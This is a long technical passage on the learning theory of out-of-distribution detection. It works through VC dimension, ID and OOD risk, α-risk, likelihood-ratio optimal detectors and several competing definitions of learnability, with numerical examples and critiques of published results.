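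Intervals on a line pass this test because the intersection of two intervals is either an interval or empty. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes pass for the same reason. Half-planes fail because their intersections include all convex polygons, which have infinite VC dimension, even though half-planes themselves have VC dimension 3 and are easy to learn from labelled data.

Suppose 1,000 points lie on a circle. A straight line can separate any one of them from the other 999. Let the separated point be OOD and the others be equally likely ID inputs. After 100 training examples, at least 900 points remain unseen, and any of them could be the OOD point. If the learner accepts them all, it accepts every OOD input. If it flags them all, it flags about 90% of ID inputs. With enough points on the circle, the same problem arises for any fixed sample size. It also arises for discs, because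 a large enough disc can exclude any one point and contain the rest.

Learning can fail even for a class of detectors defined without geometry. *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (a 2026 paper) considers the class of detectors that flag at most one point, which has VC dimension 1. This class is not learnable in Valiant's original model, even though that model also lets the learner choose inputs and ask whether they are positive.

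Extra information can remove the obstacle without changing the class. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) give the learner unlabelled samples from a reference distribution. They require that any region that is rare under this distribution is also rare among the test inputs. Every class of finite VC dimension, including half-planes, then becomes learnable, because the reference samples show the learner where test inputs may fall outside the ID sample.

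Garov and Chaudhuri instead let the learner choose from all subsets. In the realizable case, this doesn't make learning harder, because a learner that finds a near-perfect detector in a smaller class has also found one among all subsets. They add that the choice of class doesn't affect the domain space's learnability as long as the space stays realizable. That is too strong, because a smaller class can exclude the only detector the learner could safely choose.

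Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 2 and 3, and the ID input is always 1. In one domain the OOD input is always 2, and in the other it is always 3. If the detector may accept any subset of the inputs, the learner can choose the one that accepts only 1 and be right in both domains. But suppose the class contains only two detectors, one accepting 1 and 2 and the other accepting 1 and 3. Each domain still has a perfect detector in the class, but the training sample is the same in both, so the learner can't tell which to choose. Either choice accepts every OOD input in one of the domains.

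Ben-David and colleagues prove that a learner restricted to its own class can avoid this trap exactly when the class has finite VC dimension and the learner can randomize its guesses so that it is unlikely to accept any particular input it has no evidence for. Suppose the class consists of one detector for each whole number i from 2 upwards, which accepts only 1 and i. A learner that has seen only 1s must still accept one other number. If it picks that number at random from a million candidates, it will accept any particular OOD input with probability at most one in a million.

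## ID risk, OOD risk and their weighted sum

A detector can mistakenly flag an ID input or accept an OOD one, and these mistakes may do different amounts of harm. A driving system that flags an ordinary street might brake for no reason, while one that accepts an unfamiliar scene might drive on when it should have stopped. In learning theory, each type of mistake therefore has its own risk, and the two risks are combined in a weighted sum.

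A loss function ℓ sets the cost of each mistake. It takes the detector's output and the correct label, and Fang and colleagues require only that it be zero when the two agree and positive when they differ. For a two-way detector h,

ID risk = the average of ℓ(h(x), 1) over inputs x from D_in,

OOD risk = the average of ℓ(h(x), 0) over inputs x from D_out.

With the 0–1 loss, the ID risk is the probability that the detector flags an ID input as OOD, and the OOD risk is the probability that it accepts an OOD input as ID. Garov and Chaudhuri write this loss with an equality sign, which would make it 1 for correct answers, but it has to be 1 when the labels differ.

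Papers on detectors often report a "false positive rate" instead, which can mean either risk. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) counts acceptance as the positive answer, so its false positive rate is the OOD risk. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) counts flagging as the positive answer, so its false positive rate is the ID risk.

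For a test input, the expected loss is the OOD risk if it comes from D_out and the ID risk if it comes from D_in. Weighting these by α and 1 − α, the shares of OOD and ID inputs, gives the α-risk:

α-risk = (1 − α) × ID risk + α × OOD risk.

With the 0–1 loss, the α-risk is the probability that the detector gets a random test input wrong. For example, a detector that flags 5% of ID inputs and accepts 30% of OOD inputs has an α-risk of 0.075 when α is 0.1, and 0.175 when α is 0.5. The rest of this section uses the 0–1 loss unless stated otherwise.

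### Detectors that ignore the input

A detector that accepts every input has an ID risk of 0 and an OOD risk of 1, so its α-risk is α. A detector that flags every input has an ID risk of 1 and an OOD risk of 0, so its α-risk is 1 − α. Anyone who knows α can therefore achieve an α-risk of min(α, 1 − α) without looking at the inputs.

Flagging a random fraction p of inputs as OOD gives an ID risk of p and an OOD risk of 1 − p. These add up to 1 for every p, so a detector is better than random flagging only if its two risks add up to less than 1.

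When OOD inputs are rare, it is hard to achieve a lower risk than by accepting every input. At α = 0.01, accepting every input is wrong on 1% of test inputs. A detector that catches every OOD input but flags 5% of ID inputs is wrong on 4.95%, although many users would prefer it. This detector ranks lower under the 0–1 loss because a missed OOD input and a false alarm count equally. The ranking reverses if a miss is weighted more than 4.95 times as heavily as a false alarm.

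For a two-way detector, we can penalize misses and false alarms unequally by changing α instead of the loss. Suppose 5% of test inputs are OOD and the penalty for a miss is 19 times that for a false alarm. The ID risk then gets a weight of 0.95 × 1 and the OOD risk a weight of 0.05 × 19, which is also 0.95. Up to a constant factor, this is the 0–1 problem with α = 0.5. So α can represent how much a miss matters as well as how often OOD inputs occur. *SCOD* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2024) separates these two meanings. Its α is a relative penalty that the user chooses, and its objective doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, which the paper notes often changes over time.

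### Two overlapping intervals

Let the ID inputs be uniform on [0, 1] and the OOD inputs uniform on [0.8, 1.8]. The detector accepts x if x ≤ t. For t between 0.8 and 1, it flags the ID inputs between t and 1 and accepts the OOD inputs between 0.8 and t, so

ID risk = 1 − t and OOD risk = t − 0.8.

The two risks add up to 0.2 throughout this range, so moving the threshold only trades one for the other. Lowering t below 0.8 increases the ID risk without reducing the OOD risk, which is already zero. Similarly, raising t from 1 towards 1.8 only increases the OOD risk. The best threshold must therefore lie between 0.8 and 1, where

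α-risk = (1 − α)(1 − t) + α(t − 0.8).

When t increases by a small amount, the α-risk changes by 2α − 1 times that amount. If α is below 1/2, the α-risk falls as t rises, so the best threshold is t = 1, with an α-risk of 0.2α. If α is above 1/2, the best threshold is t = 0.8, with an α-risk of 0.2(1 − α). If α is 1/2, every threshold from 0.8 to 1 gives an α-risk of 0.1. The lowest α-risk is therefore 0.2·min(α, 1 − α), a fifth of the lowest we can get by ignoring the input.

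| Detector | ID risk | OOD risk | α-risk at α = 0.2 | α-risk at α = 0.5 | α-risk at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| t = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| t = 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| t = 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| t = 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| t = 1.3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Accept everything | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

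Either risk can be zero here, but not both at once. The best detector also changes with α, which is an obstacle for a learner that isn't given α.

### The best possible detector

To check whether a more complicated detector could beat the best threshold, we can work out the best detector of all. Let f_in and f_out be the densities of D_in and D_out relative to a common measure. Accepting an input x adds α·f_out(x) to the α-risk, because it is a mistake whenever x is OOD. Flagging x adds (1 − α)·f_in(x), because it is a mistake whenever x is ID. The decision at one input doesn't affect the cost at any other, so the best detector takes the cheaper option at every input:

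accept x if (1 − α)·f_in(x) ≥ α·f_out(x), and flag it otherwise.

In other words, it accepts an input that is at least as likely to be ID as OOD. Garov and Chaudhuri state the same rule, although the sentence that applies it reverses the inequality. Adding up the cheaper option over all inputs gives the unavoidable risk, which no detector can beat:

unavoidable risk = ∫ min{(1 − α)·f_in(x), α·f_out(x)} dx.

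In the interval example, the minimum is zero below 0.8, where there are no OOD inputs, and above 1, where there are no ID inputs. Between 0.8 and 1 both densities are 1, so the minimum is min(α, 1 − α) over a length of 0.2. The integral is 0.2·min(α, 1 − α), the same value that the best threshold achieved, so no detector can do better than that threshold.

Overlap makes the unavoidable risk positive for every α strictly between 0 and 1, and Fang and colleagues prove this for general losses. They take a region where both densities are at least 1/m for some m. Every answer in that region is wrong for either the ID or the OOD inputs there, so the two losses, weighted by 1 − α and α, add up to at least some positive amount c. The α-risk is therefore at least c/m times the size of the region. For the two intervals, m is 1, the size is 0.2 and c is min(α, 1 − α), so the bound is exact. A domain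 space that contains a domain with overlap can't be realizable, whatever the hypothesis class.

The integral has an especially simple form at α = 1/2. The smaller of two numbers is half their sum minus half their difference, so

unavoidable risk at α = 1/2 = (1 − TV)/2, where TV = ½ ∫ |f_in(x) − f_out(x)| dx.

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. For the two intervals it is 0.8, which gives the same 0.1 as before.

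Many detectors use only a score computed from the input, so how well they can do depends on how far apart the ID and OOD score distributions are. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) accordingly measures OOD detection by the total variation distance between the distributions of a classifier's confidence levels on ID and OOD inputs. This distance can't exceed the distance between the input distributions, and it can be much smaller. Suppose we score each input in the interval example by its distance from 0.9. The ID and OOD inputs are mirror images around that point, so their scores have the same distribution. At α = 1/2, the unavoidable risk is 0.5 for a detector that uses only this score, five times the risk for one that uses the input itself.

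### The likelihood ratio

Dividing the optimal rule by α·f_in(x) shows that the detector should accept x when

f_out(x)/f_in(x) ≤ (1 − α)/α.

The left-hand side is the likelihood ratio, which compares how likely x is under the two distributions and doesn't depend on α. At α = 0.2, the detector flags inputs whose density under D_out is more than 4 times their density under D_in. At α = 0.01, the ratio has to exceed 99.

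Paplhám and colleagues point out that if we limit one risk and minimise the other, instead of minimising a weighted sum, the same ratio is optimal and only the threshold changes. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933, which shows that no other score can achieve a lower OOD risk at the same ID risk.

We can estimate the ID density from the training data, so it is a natural substitute for the likelihood ratio. Accepting inputs with high ID density is equivalent to using the ratio when f_out is constant over all the inputs that can occur, but can work badly otherwise. In the interval example, f_in is 1 everywhere on [0, 1], so a threshold on f_in can't separate the inputs below 0.8 from those in the overlap. At α = 0.8, the best such detector accepts all of [0, 1] and has an α-risk of 0.16, four times the unavoidable risk.

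### What the training data can measure

The learner can't get f_out from the training data, so it can't compute the likelihood ratio. We also lack f_out when we evaluate a finished detector, but we can still estimate its ID risk. Suppose we set aside 2,000 ID examples that weren't used to choose the detector, and it flags 100 of them. The estimated ID risk is 5%, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, which would shrink with more examples.

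The OOD risk could still be anything from 0 to 1. If we know that α is 0.1, an ID risk of 5% contributes 0.045 to the α-risk and the OOD risk contributes between 0 and 0.1, so the α-risk lies between 0.045 and 0.145. Unlimited ID data would give us the exact ID risk, but the range would still be 0.1 wide.

A domain space can narrow the range of possible OOD risks. Suppose the ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and the detector accepts x ≤ 1. Its OOD risk is 0.2 if the OOD inputs are uniform on [0.8, 1.8], and 0 if they are uniform on [2, 3]. If the domain space allows only these two cases, the OOD risk is at most 0.2. If it also allows OOD inputs that are uniform on [0, 0.5], the OOD risk could be 1.

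Testing on OOD examples also estimates the OOD risk, but only for the distribution that produced those examples. A test on OOD inputs from [2, 3] would show an OOD risk of zero even if the detector later receives inputs from [0.8, 1.8], where its OOD risk is 0.2.

### ID risk with several classes

If the system also has to classify ID inputs, its possible outputs are the K class labels and K + 1 for OOD. Under the 0–1 loss, an ID input now counts as an error if the system flags it or gives it the wrong class:

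ID risk = P(flags an ID input) + P(accepts an ID input but gives it the wrong class).

Suppose a cat-and-dog system is tested on 1,000 ID photographs. It wrongly flags 50 as OOD and mislabels 30 of those it accepts, so its estimated ID risk is 8%. A system that flags 10 and mislabels 70 has the same estimated ID risk. We can't tell from the ID risk alone whether the detector or the classifier needs work.

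Flagging an ID input doesn't always increase this risk. If the classifier would have mislabelled 20 of the 50 flagged photographs, flagging those 20 leaves the risk unchanged. The 0–1 loss counts a wrongly flagged input the same as a wrong label, even though a user might much prefer "I don't know" to a confident mistake.

The OOD risk is still the probability of accepting an OOD input, whichever class the system then assigns to it. This definition can be harsh when OOD inputs may show familiar objects, as in Garov and Chaudhuri's version of the problem. If cartoons are OOD and the system accepts a cartoon cat and correctly labels it as a cat, that counts as an error. They suggest that other losses could depend on where an OOD input lies, since a classifier may handle some OOD inputs well and others badly.

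With a general loss, flagging an ID input can be cheaper than misclassifying it. Fang and colleagues exclude this in one of their positive results by assuming that

ℓ(y₂, y₁) ≤ ℓ(K + 1, y₁) for all ID classes y₁ and y₂.

The first argument is the system's answer and the second is the true class. Under this condition, the loss for giving an ID input the wrong class is never greater than the loss for flagging it as OOD. The 0–1 loss meets the condition because it is 1 for both mistakes.

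The condition ensures that flagging an ID input as OOD can't reduce the ID risk. Whatever the input's true class, the loss from assigning any class label is at most the loss from flagging, so the same holds on average when the true class is uncertain. Fang and colleagues use this to show that the best classifier that never flags an input has as low an ID risk as the best combined system. When the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, a perfect detector accepts all ID inputs, and the condition guarantees that accepting them is also optimal for classification.

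A medical system that sorts skin images into moles and melanomas might well break the condition. Suppose confusing the two incurs a loss of 10 either way, while flagging an image incurs a loss of 1 because a doctor then looks at it. If an ID image is equally likely to show either, guessing has an expected loss of 5, so the system should flag the image even if OOD images never occur. A perfect OOD detector would accept the image because it is ID, and the classifier would have to guess.

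### When the best detector and the best classifier make a bad pair

The 0–1 loss meets the condition, but combining the best detector with the best classifier can still fail to minimise the risk when ID and OOD inputs overlap. In Garov and Chaudhuri's earlier example, two equally likely ID classes and the OOD inputs are all uniform on (0, 1), and α is 0.4. The combination has a risk of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, while flagging every input as OOD has a risk of 0.6.

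The optimal detector accepts every input because (1 − α)·f_in is 0.6 and α·f_out is 0.4. The optimal combined system must also name the class. Each class has probability 0.3, which is less than the 0.4 probability of OOD, so the system rejects every input.

This happens for a range of α. With two indistinguishable classes, flagging everything has a lower risk than guessing when α is above 1/3, but the best two-way detector accepts everything until α reaches 1/2. With K equally likely and indistinguishable classes, the range starts at 1/(K + 1), which is about 9% for ten classes. With ten classes and α = 0.4, the detector and classifier together have a risk of 0.94, while flagging everything has a risk of 0.6.

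The 2023 paper by Franc and colleagues gives the general rule for the best combined system. Let r(x) be the expected loss of the best classifier at x, given that x is ID. Let a be the cost of flagging an ID input and b the cost of accepting an OOD one, with no cost for correctly flagging an OOD input. Flagging x then adds (1 − α)·f_in(x)·a to the risk, while accepting x adds (1 − α)·f_in(x)·r(x) + α·f_out(x)·b. Comparing these and dividing by (1 − α)·f_in(x) gives the rule:

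accept x if r(x) + b · α/(1 − α) · f_out(x)/f_in(x) ≤ a.

The system should therefore flag an input if it is likely enough to be OOD, if the classifier is likely enough to get it wrong, or if the combined risk is too high. In Garov and Chaudhuri's example, a and b are 1, r(x) is 0.5 and the second term is 2/3. The sum is about 1.17, so the system should flag everything. With a single ID class, the classifier has no classes to confuse, so r(x) is zero and the rule reduces to the one for two-way detectors. In the skin example, there are no OOD inputs at that point, but r(x) is 5 and a is 1, so the rule flags the image.

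The best ID classifier is still the right one to use on accepted inputs, but the detector has to change to account for where the classifier is unreliable. The best combined system can therefore consist of a separate detector and classifier, but we can't find that detector by minimising the two-way α-risk.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule of the same form and show why the maximum softmax probability, a measure of the classifier's confidence, can't replace it. Suppose the two ID classes are again indistinguishable on (0, 1), but the OOD inputs all lie in the upper half. The ideal classifier gives each class a probability of 1/2 at every point, so the maximum softmax probability is the same in both halves and can't be used to locate the OOD inputs. The likelihood ratio, however,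 is 0 in the lower half and 2 in the upper half.

In practice, we have to estimate both terms of the rule. We can estimate r(x) from the labeled ID data, but we can't estimate the likelihood ratio from ID data alone. When they have only ID data, Narasimhan and colleagues therefore replace the ratio with an existing OOD score. How well this works depends on how closely the score follows the ratio.

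Franc and colleagues used synthetic data to test whether combining the likelihood ratio with the classifier's expected loss improves results. They required each system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs, then measured its error rate on the ID inputs it accepted. The likelihood ratio alone gave an error rate of 15.7%, while a combination with adjustable weights reduced it to 13.3%. The expected loss alone could not meet both requirements.

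## What it means for OOD detection to be learnable

Sometimes no detector has an α-risk of zero, so the definitions of learnability use the excess risk, which is the α-risk of the learner's detector minus the lowest α-risk that detectors in the learner's hypothesis class reach or approach. Roughly, OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm can make the excess risk as small as we like, given enough ID examples. The published definitions differ on whether the algorithm knows α and on whether one sample size must be enough for every domain.

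### One rate for every domain

Fang and colleagues call OOD detection learnable, for a given domain space and hypothesis class H, if there are an algorithm A and a sequence ε(n) that falls to zero such that, for every domain D in the space and every n,

average over samples S of [risk of A(S) in D − lowest risk in D of any detector in H] ≤ ε(n).

Here S consists of n examples from D's ID distribution, and the risk is the α-risk at D's value of α.

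The definition fixes the algorithm before the domain, so a single algorithm has to work in every domain in the space. It also fixes the rate ε(n) before the domain, so we know the bound on the average excess risk before collecting any data. For example, if ε(10,000) is 0.02, then 10,000 examples bring that risk down to 0.02 or less in every domain. If α is zero in every domain and the space contains every ID distribution, the definition becomes ordinary agnostic PAC learnability.

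PAC learning usually requires a small excess risk with high probability rather than on average, but the two requirements are equivalent when the loss is bounded. If the average excess risk is at most ε(n), then by Markov's inequality the excess risk is at least ε with probability at most ε(n)/ε. So ε(n) ≤ 0.0025 is enough for an excess risk below 0.05 with probability at least 95%. If ε(n) is 1/√n, that takes 160,000 examples. Conversely, if the excess risk is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, its average under the 0–1 loss is at most ε + δ.

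### Every OOD probability at once

A learner can meet this definition by using its knowledge of α. In the earlier example, ID inputs are uniform on [0, 1] and OOD inputs on [0.8, 1.8]. If the space contains only this domain, with α = 0.2, the best detector accepts everything up to 1, so an algorithm that always returns this detector has zero excess risk without looking at any data. At α = 0.8, the same detector has an α-risk of 0.16, while the lowest possible is 0.04.

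Fang and colleagues therefore define strong learnability, which requires the bound to hold for every α from 0 to 1. The algorithm doesn't receive α, so the same detector has to do well at all these values. At α = 0 the α-risk is just the ID risk, and at α = 1 it is just the OOD risk, so a strong learner must bring both close to their lowest values. That is also sufficient. If each risk is within ε of its lowest value, the α-risk is within ε of

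(1 − α) × lowest ID risk + α × lowest OOD risk,

and no detector in the class can have an α-risk below this sum. Fang and colleagues' linear and compatibility conditions describe when a class contains detectors that nearly minimise both risks.

Strong learning is impossible with the two overlapping intervals. Any detector's ID and OOD risks add up to at least 0.2, although either one can be zero on its own. At least one of them is therefore 0.1 or more, so the excess risk is at least 0.1 at α = 0 or at α = 1, however many examples the learner has.

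Learnability and strong learnability are equivalent in priori-unknown spaces, which contain every mixture of an ID and an OOD distribution whenever they contain one. All these mixtures have the same ID distribution, so the algorithm trains on samples from the same distribution and returns the same detectors for all of them. The ordinary definition requires those detectors to do well at every α below 1. The bound extends to α = 1 because the α-risk of any detector changes continuously with α. Fang and colleagues also prove that a domain space is strongly learnable exactly when it becomes learnable after we add all the missing mixtures, which is why they mostly study priori-unknown spaces.

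### Sample sizes that depend on the domain

Garov and Chaudhuri treat α as a fixed number that the learner knows, rather than as part of the domain. They call OOD detection uniformly learnable if there are an algorithm and a function N(ε, δ) such that, for every domain and all ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, the algorithm draws at most N(ε, δ) ID examples and, with probability at least 1 − δ, returns a detector in H whose excess risk is at most ε. Without class labels, this definition is equivalent to Fang and colleagues' ordinary learnability for a space in which every domain has the same α.

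Non-uniform learnability drops the function N. The algorithm may keep drawing examples without a preset limit, provided that it stops with probability 1 and its detector then meets the same guarantee. The number of examples is finite in each domain, but there may be no bound that holds across all domains.

For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers. In each domain, the ID inputs are equally likely to be any of k numbers, and the OOD inputs come from the remaining numbers. The learner doesn't know k or which numbers are ID. It can accept the numbers it has seen and flag all others. This detector never accepts an OOD input, but after 50 examples it flags about 0.5% of ID inputs on average if k is 10, and about 95% if k is 1,000.

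The learner can use the data to decide when to stop. It collects a batch of examples, builds a detector that accepts only the numbers in that batch, and tests the detector on fresh ID examples. If the detector flags any of them, the learner collects a larger batch and tries again. A detector with an ID risk above ε passes a test of m examples with probability at most e^(−εm). If round i uses log(2^i/δ)/ε test examples, such a detector passes with probability at most δ/2^i, and these probabilities sum to at most δ over all rounds. For ε = δ = 0.05, the test needs 74 examples in round one and 199 in round ten. The learner eventually stops because there are only k numbers to see, so this domain space is non-uniformly learnable.

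OOD detection isn't uniformly learnable in general. Suppose a learner always stops within N examples. Choose half of the numbers from 1 to 4N at random, and let ID inputs be uniform on that half and OOD inputs uniform on the other. The learner has seen at most N of the 2N ID numbers, and it can't tell the unseen ones from the OOD numbers. At α = 1/2, its best choice is to flag every unseen number, which flags at least half the ID inputs and gives an α-risk of at least 1/4. This bound holds on average over the random choice of halves, so for every N, at least one choice gives a domain where the learner's average α-risk is at least 1/4.

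### Knowing when to stop

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe consistency as an even weaker notion than non-uniform learnability. It drops the requirement to stop once the sample is large enough, so a consistent learner only has to approach the lowest risk in each domain as the sample grows.

Suppose the possible inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the hypothesis class contains only detector A, which flags 2 and accepts the rest, and detector B, which flags 3 and accepts the rest. In the base domain, the ID input is always 1 and the OOD input is always 2. In domain k, for each integer k ≥ 2, the ID input is 4 with probability 1/k and is 1 otherwise, and the OOD input is always 3. A learner that chooses A until it sees a 4, and B from then on, is consistent.

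But no learner can safely choose A, however many 1s it has seen. To succeed in the base domain, it must choose A after some number of examples that are all 1. Suppose that number is 1,000. In domain 1,000,000, the first 1,000 examples are also all 1 with probability 99.9%, and in that case the learner chooses A and accepts every OOD input.

### The textbook meaning of "nonuniform"

In supervised learning, nonuniform learnability has an older meaning, which *Measure Theoretic Approach to Nonuniform Learnability* (2020) states formally. For each predictor h in the class, there must be a sample size m(ε, δ, h) large enough that, under every distribution, the learner's risk exceeds that of h by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size may depend on h but not on the distribution. Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai, who apparently introduced the notion in 1988, proved that a class is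 nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of classes with finite VC dimension.

Garov and Chaudhuri present their definition as an extension of the textbook one, but theirs lets the sample size vary even when the competing detector stays the same. In the whole-number example, the detector that accepts the even numbers is perfect whenever all ID inputs are even and all OOD inputs are odd. The textbook definition would require a single sample size for all these domains when comparing the learner with that detector. The learner that accepts only the numbers it has seen can't meet this requirement, because it needs more examples when there are a million even ID numbers than when there are ten.

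*A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020) places the textbook notion between PAC learning, where the rate depends only on the number of examples, and universal learning, where the rate may depend on the whole distribution. Garov and Chaudhuri's version is closest to universal learning but also requires the learner to stop.

| Notion | OOD probability α | What the sample size may depend on, besides accuracy and confidence | When the learner knows it has enough data |
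|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable (Fang and colleagues) | Part of the domain | Nothing else | Before sampling |
| Strongly learnable (Fang and colleagues) | Every value, with the same detector | Nothing else | Before sampling |
| Uniformly learnable (Garov and Chaudhuri) | One known value | Nothing else | Before sampling |
| Non-uniformly learnable (Garov and Chaudhuri) | One known value | The domain | When the algorithm stops |
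| Nonuniformly learnable (textbook) | None | The competing predictor | Not in general |
| Consistent (textbook) | None | The competing predictor and the distribution | Not in general |

*Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2026) questions whether the textbook notion is useful, since the required sample size depends on the best predictor in the class, which the learner doesn't know. Garov and Chaudhuri's version partly avoids this objection, because the algorithm stops only when it can give its guarantee. Still, a hospital training a detector this way couldn't tell in advance whether it would need a thousand scans or a million.

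### The realizable and agnostic cases

A domain space is realizable in a hypothesis class if, for every domain, the class contains detectors with α-risk arbitrarily close to zero, even if none reaches zero. Suppose the ID input is 1, 2, 3 and so on with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the OOD input is always 0, and each detector accepts only the numbers from 1 to some t. Every detector then has an ID risk of 2^(−t), which approaches zero as t grows but never reaches it. Fang and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, which requires a detector with a risk of exactly zero.

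In the agnostic case we don't assume that the class contains good detectors, so a small excess risk needn't mean a small risk. If ID and OOD inputs are both uniform on [0, 1] and α is 0.2, no detector has a lower risk than the one that accepts everything. An algorithm that always returns this detector has zero excess risk. By Garov and Chaudhuri's definition this domain is uniformly learnable, although the detector misses every OOD input. In the realizable case, a small excess risk does mean few mistakes.

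### Why knowing α makes no difference in the realizable case

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a realizable space is learnable at one known α strictly between 0 and 1, it is also learnable when α is unknown and can take any value. They prove this by turning a learner for the known α into one that makes both risks small.

Suppose we want both risks to be at most ε. We run the original learner with a stricter target, so that with probability at least 1 − δ its detector satisfies

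(1 − α) × ID risk + α × OOD risk ≤ ε · min{α, 1 − α}.

Neither term on the left can be negative, so each is at most the right-hand side. The ID risk is therefore at most ε · min{α, 1 − α}/(1 − α), and the OOD risk is at most ε · min{α, 1 − α}/α. Both bounds are at most ε. For any other OOD probability α′, the α′-risk is a weighted average of these two risks, so it is also at most ε. The new learner uses the same number of examples as the original learner with the stricter target, so the argument works for both uniform and non-uniform learnability.

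For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the target is ε · min{α, 1 − α} = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005. The paper prints ε/min{α, 1 − α}, which must be a mistake because it would give a target of 0.5. A detector that accepts everything has an α-risk of 0.1, so it would meet that target while missing every OOD input.

If the sample size grows in proportion to 1/ε, the stricter target requires ten times as many examples at α = 0.1 and a thousand times as many at α = 0.001. A learner built for α = 1/2 only has to halve its target, so it is the natural choice when α is unknown. The argument fails at α = 0 and α = 1, where a learner can get zero risk by accepting or flagging everything.

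It also fails in the agnostic case, because a small excess risk at one α no longer guarantees that both risks are small. The overlapping intervals are learnable at every known α but not when α is unknown. Garov and Chaudhuri conclude that agnostic detection with an unknown α is practically impossible without unrealistic extra assumptions.

### Whether the hypothesis class still matters

Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a realizable space is learnable within a class, it is also learnable when all subsets are allowed. They don't prove the converse, and the earlier example with inputs 1, 2 and 3 shows that it is false. Their claim that the choice of class doesn't affect the learnability of a realizable space is therefore too strong.

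The converse can fail even when the smaller class allows a consistent learner, as in the four-input example. The detector that accepts 1 and 4 and flags 2 and 3 is perfect in every domain, so a learner that may use any subset can return it without drawing any examples. If the learner can choose only A or B, the space is still realizable but not even non-uniformly learnable.

This differs from ordinary supervised learning, where choosing a predictor from within the class is sufficient, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) notes. Adversarially robust learning is a parallel case, in which a predictor must be right on an input and on every permitted alteration of it. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (2019) proves that every class with finite VC dimension is learnable in this sense, but that some of these classes are learnable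 only if the learner may return a predictor from outside the class.

Garov and Chaudhuri prove the direction that their impossibility results rely on. If a space isn't learnable with all subsets allowed, it isn't learnable in any class in which it is realizable, whether the class consists of intervals or neural networks. Their positive results don't automatically carry over to a smaller class, because we have to check that it contains suitable detectors for the learner to return. For instance, a learner that returns a detector accepting only the numbers it has seen can't be used if the class contains no such detectors.

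### The worst domain, one input at a time

All these definitions require success in every domain, so one hard domain can make a space unlearnable even if that domain never occurs in practice. Benchmarks are less demanding because they test detectors on only a few dataset pairs, which are not chosen adversarially. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest studying the average-case risk instead, and expect this to allow more positive results.

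To take an average, we have to assign probabilities to the domains. Suppose that in the whole-number example, domains with at most ten ID numbers have a total probability of 99%. The learner that accepts only the numbers it has seen then has an average ID risk of at most about 1.5% after 50 examples, even though its risk is close to 100% in some domains.

More generally, once we assign such probabilities, a non-uniform learner needs only a fixed sample size. It always stops eventually, so for some number M, it stops within M examples 99% of the time. Cutting it off at M examples adds at most 0.01 to its average risk. But M depends on the probabilities, and we have to justify them.

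Averaging over domains doesn't help if hard domains are common. In the argument with the numbers 1 to 4N, we chose the domain at random, and the average risk was still at least 1/4. Garov and Chaudhuri also draw the domain at random in their proof that some spaces have no uniform learner. A positive average-case result would therefore have to assume that hard domains are rare.

The definitions also evaluate a detector on one test input at a time and require the learner to finalize it before seeing any test data. Garov and Chaudhuri propose giving the learner a batch of unlabelled test inputs, or letting it update the detector during testing. They point out that the learner could use a batch to estimate α.

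In the earlier example, the ID source is a fair die and the OOD source is a loaded die that always lands on six. A single six could come from either. In a large batch where a share α of the rolls comes from the loaded die, the share of sixes is about (1 − α)/6 + α. If half the rolls are sixes, α must be about 0.4. A six is then OOD with probability 0.4/0.5 = 80%, and the best detector flags every six. Its α-risk is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a detector that accepts everything.

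This estimate relies on knowing the loaded die's probabilities. If the OOD source could be any die, the whole batch might come from a die that lands on six half the time, making α equal to 1. From the batch alone, the learner can conclude only that α is at least about 0.4, so it needs a domain space to narrow α down further.

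## When the two risks can be minimised together

A learner that doesn't know α needs a detector that brings both the ID risk and the OOD risk close to their lowest values. Fang and colleagues express the existence of such detectors as the linear condition. For every domain in the space and every α from 0 up to but not including 1,

lowest α-risk = (1 − α) × lowest ID risk + α × lowest OOD risk.

Each "lowest" is taken over all detectors in the hypothesis class, and the three values may come from different detectors. The left side is never smaller than the right, and it is larger when the detectors that do best on ID inputs do badly on OOD inputs.

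### Why the condition is necessary

Plotted against α, a single detector's α-risk is a straight line from its ID risk at α = 0 to its OOD risk at α = 1. The lowest α-risk follows whichever detector's line is lowest at each α, so it may bend, but the linear condition requires it to be straight.

In a priori-unknown space, the learner's training samples don't depend on α. Let a be the average ID risk of the detector it returns after n examples, and b the average OOD risk. Neither depends on α, so the learner's average α-risk is

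(1 − α)·a + α·b,

which is again a straight line. If OOD detection is learnable, this line lies within ε(n) of the lowest α-risk at every α, and ε(n) falls to zero as n grows. Straight lines can only get arbitrarily close to a curve at every point if the curve is straight too. The curve starts at the lowest ID risk and approaches the lowest OOD risk as α approaches 1, so the linear condition must hold.

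An experiment in the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues suggested when the two risks can be minimised together. They trained the energy-based detector on 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000 examples and plotted its α-risk and the lowest possible α-risk against α. When the ID and OOD data overlapped, the lowest α-risk was a curve, which the detector's straight lines could not match. When there was a gap between the ID and OOD data, the lowest α-risk was a straight line.

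### Why it is sufficient for a single domain

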